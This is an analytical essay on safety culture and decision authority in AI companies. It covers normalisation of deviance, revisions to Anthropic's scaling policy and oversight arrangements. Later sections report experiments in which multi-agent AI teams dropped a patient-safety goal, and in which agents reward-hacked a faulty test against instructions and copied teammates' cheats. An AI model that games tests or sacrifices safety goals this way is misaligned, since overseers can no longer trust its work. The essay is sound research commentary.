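Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies may be drifting towards failure in the way Vaughan said NASA did, however capable their models turn out to be. They draw on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software that pushed the nose down in rare situations. During development, the company gave this software more power and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled concerns raised by their own engineers.

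Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in these cases and think that all four are at work in AI companies.

| Mechanism | How it works | Their evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People see safety work as delay, and anyone urging caution has to prove the danger | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
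| Structural secrecy | Warnings don't reach the people who decide | Safety researchers have resigned publicly, saying that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Overseers come to rely on the people they oversee | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence is uneven. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted in AI just as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. In a more recent counterexample, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out a danger. The resignations show that some researchers disagreed strongly with their employers, but they don't show structural secrecy, because the executives may have heard the warnings and rejected them.

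The point about oversight is better supported, since anyone can read the policies and see who enforces them. But "erosion" is an odd word for it, because AI companies have never had much independent oversight.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. The full record of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, so they cannot prove it is happening now. The resignations and changes to safety policies would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure a burnt O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. AI companies also employ many safety researchers and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to check.

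### A test using the companies' own policies

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an AI company is learning or normalising danger. AI companies often revise their published safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its danger thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If it is normalising danger, the revisions should follow competitors' moves and the wording should become more permissive. They leave this test for future work.

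Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a convenient place to try it on a small scale. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's published revision log (Anthropic, 2026), and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Version | Main change | Reason given | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test models every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed tests | Looser |
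| 2.1, March 2025 | Add a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify when stronger safeguards apply | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Exclude more kinds of insider from a security standard | None in the log | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drop safeguards promised regardless of competitors; add public risk reports | One company cannot make the industry safe | Looser limits, more disclosure |
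| 3.1, April 2026 | Define one threshold more clearly; confirm that the company may still pause | Readers' comments | Neither |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the company's trustees request outside reviews | None in the log | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revise a threshold for chemical and biological weapons | To match the danger better | Unclear |

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Tech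 Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic would still consider slowing down if it had a "significant lead", or strong evidence that its competitors were also taking robust precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

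This looks like what Barkett and colleagues predict for normalisation, but NASA's engineers had persuaded themselves that the joint was safe enough. Anthropic made its change openly and gave a reason. It said that the world needs stricter precautions than the company can promise to take alone, not that the danger had become acceptable. The change may be just as dangerous in practice, but Vaughan's theory is about people who have stopped seeing the danger. The proposed test could therefore detect that competition was loosening a policy without showing that anyone had normalised a risk.

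Timing is another difficulty. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to what it expected competitors to do. Tech Newsday reports that the revision also coincided with a meeting at which the US defence secretary reportedly told Anthropic to relax its safeguards for military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Such a demand would be a different kind of pressure from safety information or a competitor's move.

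Seven revisions are also too few to rule out chance. If each was equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, there would be about a 6% probability that at least six of the seven loosened it. A better test would cover several companies. Raters who did not know the date or the company would judge each change, and someone else would list the safety incidents and competitors' releases to compare the changes with.

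### Why permission to object may not be enough

Companies often respond to criticism like this by promising a better safety culture. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, doubt that anyone can install one. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two groups.) They warn that culture "is not an operating system". It grows out of an organisation's history and incentives, so a training course won't produce it.

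They think technology companies have failed to learn six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators.

Kroll and colleagues distinguish letting people raise a concern from acting on it. They care most about whether the organisation "has agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive", so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. OpenAI's testers could say that GPT-4o felt wrong, but apparently nobody had decided what should happen if they did. Appointing an official critic may not solve this. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when others could tell the person was only playing a part.

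The case of Silicon Valley Bank is awkward for supporters of local authority. Specialists in the bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. In response, they changed the assumptions in the model they used to measure that risk. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Delegation can also be a way to avoid blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her. Kroll and colleagues argue that companies often leave a person nominally in control who has neither the information nor the means to prevent an accident. A junior tester who had to sign off a model in a hurry would be in much the same position. Giving operators authority therefore makes sense only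 if they have the time and information to say no and the people who designed the system remain responsible for it.

Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, so they cannot say how many companies with the same habits avoid disaster. Some of their statements about AI, such as the claim that safety reviewers lack a veto, describe the industry in general rather than particular companies.

In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, considers a safety plan for an AI company. The company would use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, and pause if the next system would be too dangerous. He thinks the plan works only if everyone with power in the company sees being ready to stop as a main part of their job.

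He gives several reasons why stopping would be hard. The warning signs may be subtle, and people tend to overlook those that would ruin their plans. Staff with nothing to do during a pause may worry about being laid off and press for work to resume. Engineers who have put up with pointless safety procedures may bypass the useful ones. And researchers who disagree with a pause can take their knowledge to a less careful company. Thiokol's engineers could have refused to launch Challenger, and nobody could then have launched it elsewhere, whereas a veto inside an AI company may stop one project while similar work continues at others.

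Changing a culture also takes time. Arnold cites a group of five hospitals in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety events after an eight-year programme. He isn't sure he believes the figures, and uses them mainly to suggest how long such a change would take even if it worked. An AI company might release many generations of models in eight years. Hospitals also get much clearer feedback, because staff can usually see when a patient has come to harm. Arnold concludes that AI companies should make changing their culture one of their top three priorities, though he admits he may not persuade anyone with different experiences.

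### Which conditions favour local authority?

AI companies differ from aircraft carriers, refineries and NASA in at least five ways that affect who should decide.

| Condition | In AI development | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the technology | Poor, from testers to executives | Local power to stop, independent approval to go |
| Clarity of warnings | Often vague | Local power to call a short pause |
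| Whether anyone can undo a release | Depends on the release | Local control of small updates, several approvals for permanent steps |
| Pace of change | New models within months | Local freedom to adapt tests, with a central record of past problems |
| Competition | Strong, and felt by everyone | Limits set outside the company |

On an aircraft carrier, decisions can pass to an expert because somebody aboard understands each part of the work. Nobody can yet explain in full why a large AI model behaves as it does. Barkett and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot verify that whatever made a model behave safely in tests will also make it behave safely in use. A tester's belief that a model is safe is therefore weak evidence, but an executive's is no better. This ignorance is a good reason to wait, so it supports giving many people the power to stop a release but not the power to approve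 one.

*Clarity.* Even formal tests of AI now depend partly on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it said that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the case for release rests partly on impressions, it seems unfair to demand numbers from a tester who objects. But vague warnings will also produce more false alarms. In the five-reviewer model, frequent false alarms meant that letting any one reviewer block a release caused many needless delays. A short pause to investigate is therefore easier to justify than a long delay on one person's word.

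A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded or undo what an agent has already done on somebody else's network. The same model can therefore need different rules at different times. A team with a second reviewer could change the wording of a prompt and watch the results, but it should need approval from someone independent to publish the model's files or give the model access to outside systems.

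Aircraft carriers replaced their crews more often than their equipment. In AI companies both may change within a year, so what a tester learned from one model may not apply to the next. Central rules also go out of date, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. These changes are a reason to let people close to a model adapt the tests. Those people also need to know what earlier teams found. When OpenAI had an outage in July 2026, the people who responded didn't understand the importance of what another team had seen in May.

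Suppose that five competing companies each have a model that would cause a disaster if released, and that each has an independent 20% chance of releasing it by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is about 67%. If one company gives each of five independent reviewers a veto, its chance of a mistaken release falls to 0.032%, using the earlier error rates, but the overall chance falls only to 59%. If all five companies do the same, the overall chance falls to about 0.16%.

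This supports the part of Anthropic's argument that says one careful company can't make the industry safe. It doesn't show that the careful company should relax, since its reviewers still made a disaster somewhat less likely. To justify relaxing, Anthropic also needs its claim that a pause could leave the world less safe because less careful developers would set the pace, and outsiders will find that claim hard to check. The company thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Competition is therefore a reason for outside limits, but it gives little reason to favour either executives or testers.

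### Who takes responsibility in a team of AI agents?

The discussion so far assumes that the operators are people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested groups of AI agents on work that a single agent could do. Their standard team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

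In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The goals conflicted, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

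Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from how the model behaved alone or how a team behaved on a different task.

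The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. The table gives the results for the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Who looked after the safety of the whole program | Did it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Nobody in particular | Partly, with two models |
| A review of each part | The reviewers | No |
| Each coder told to fix any safety problem | Everyone | No |
| Coders told to report concerns to the manager | The manager | No |
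| One coder named as safety lead | One agent, who could change any file | Often |
| A safety lead and a written safety document | The same agent, with shared guidance | Yes, most reliably |

Making everyone responsible failed, and so did sending concerns up to the manager. In the best arrangement, one agent inside the team, the safety lead, had to look at the whole system and had the power to change any part of it. This is neither simple decentralisation nor central control. The safety lead worked alongside the other coders but had the wider view that the people around the ferry at Zeebrugge lacked.

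Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a problem when they found one. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points.

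That analysis is suggestive, but it has weaknesses. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, and it had already been given the outcome of each run. It had to support each label with a quotation, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap consistently for only one model. The safety score measures only the share of sepsis cases caught, so a program that treated everyone would score 100%. A team that chose to stay nearer the budget wasn't necessarily malfunctioning, although most people would probably prefer the single agents' choice.

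### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents also learn from what their teammates get away with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test among the visible ones, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used one OpenAI model.

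Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, and that they also see in the record a method that works. Both seem to matter, because agents copied rejected cheats fairly often and accepted ones far more often.

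Warnings from honest agents helped, but their timing mattered. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

This resembles one part of the Challenger story. Once NASA headquarters had accepted some erosion of the seals, later reviews cited that decision, and anyone who raised a new objection had to argue against it. For teams of agents, Vaid recommends that warnings reach the team and hidden tests run before the system accepts any work. Letting honest agents reverse an acceptance might also help. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated.

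The spread of cheating was limited. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Would people behave the same way?

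These results may not hold for people. The agents in each team were usually copies of one model, so they shared its weaknesses. Human colleagues differ more, even if they share a culture. People also remember previous projects, have reputations to protect and can lose their jobs, which may make them more careful or less willing to object. The agents had little context beyond a few lines of instructions, and the wording strongly affected their behaviour. In Vaid's study, one sentence explaining how the system accepted code was associated with a rise in cheating from 6% to 44%, before any agent had seen a cheat.

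The results don't even hold for all models, as Claude Opus 5.5 shows. Vaid also mentions another group's study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

There is some reason to expect human teams to behave like language models. The models learn from human writing and reproduce some human habits, including conformity, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on bystanders in emergencies. But this is only a reason to test whether, in human teams, a named safety lead works better than telling everyone to take responsibility.

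The agents' behaviour matters to AI companies whether or not people behave the same way. Anthropic says in its recommendations for the industry that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that companies should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Some of the local knowledge that managers rely on would then come from agents, and a person with the authority to stop the work might learn of a problem only if an agent reported it.

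### Who can delay a release, and who can only object?

The leading companies' policies mostly leave release decisions to people at the top. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal safety group advised, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a danger threshold only after a company body had judged the safety case adequate. Anthropic says that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not oblige it to stop.

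Anthropic has gone further than this in letting people with no commercial stake check its work. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers help the trustees learn of a danger, but don't allow them to block a release.

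Employees mainly have the right to report concerns. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously tell a designated officer if they thought the company was breaking the policy. In early 2026 the company added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These measures are more useful to an employee who can point to a broken rule than to a tester who thinks a model is dangerous in a way the rules don't mention.

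California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has a similar gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A tester worried about a flattering chatbot would probably not qualify. The law also gives employees who make a report no power to delay a release.

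In the newest arrangement, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will have its own safety team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

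| Arrangement | Power it gives | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025 frameworks) | To approve or delay a release | Central |
| Anthropic's freedom to pause | To delay development | Central |
| Anthropic's trust | To request reviews and approve reviewers | Independent, to check |
| OpenAI's rule for severe alerts | To pause an activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Local, to stop |
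| Anthropic's reporting channels | To report a breach of the policy | Local, to object |
| SB 53 | To report a danger or a breach without punishment | Local, to object, partly to independent officials |
| The accord's internal teams | To monitor models | Central, to check |
| The accord's auditors and board committees | To monitor models and review compliance | Independent in form, to check |

OpenAI's alert rule is the only item in the table that lets people close to the work stop something themselves, but it covers a model's activity, not release decisions. Barkett and colleagues recommend a stronger safeguard, a safety group whose decision to delay a release can't be overridden by managers under pressure to ship. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing.

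It is not yet clear how independent the auditors will be. The companies will hire them, whereas Barkett and colleagues would prefer evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the developer. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set deadline. The companies' published commitments also don't give the auditors the power to delay a release. The auditors could be independent on paper and still be ignored, as the safety engineers in the car park at two American nuclear plants were.
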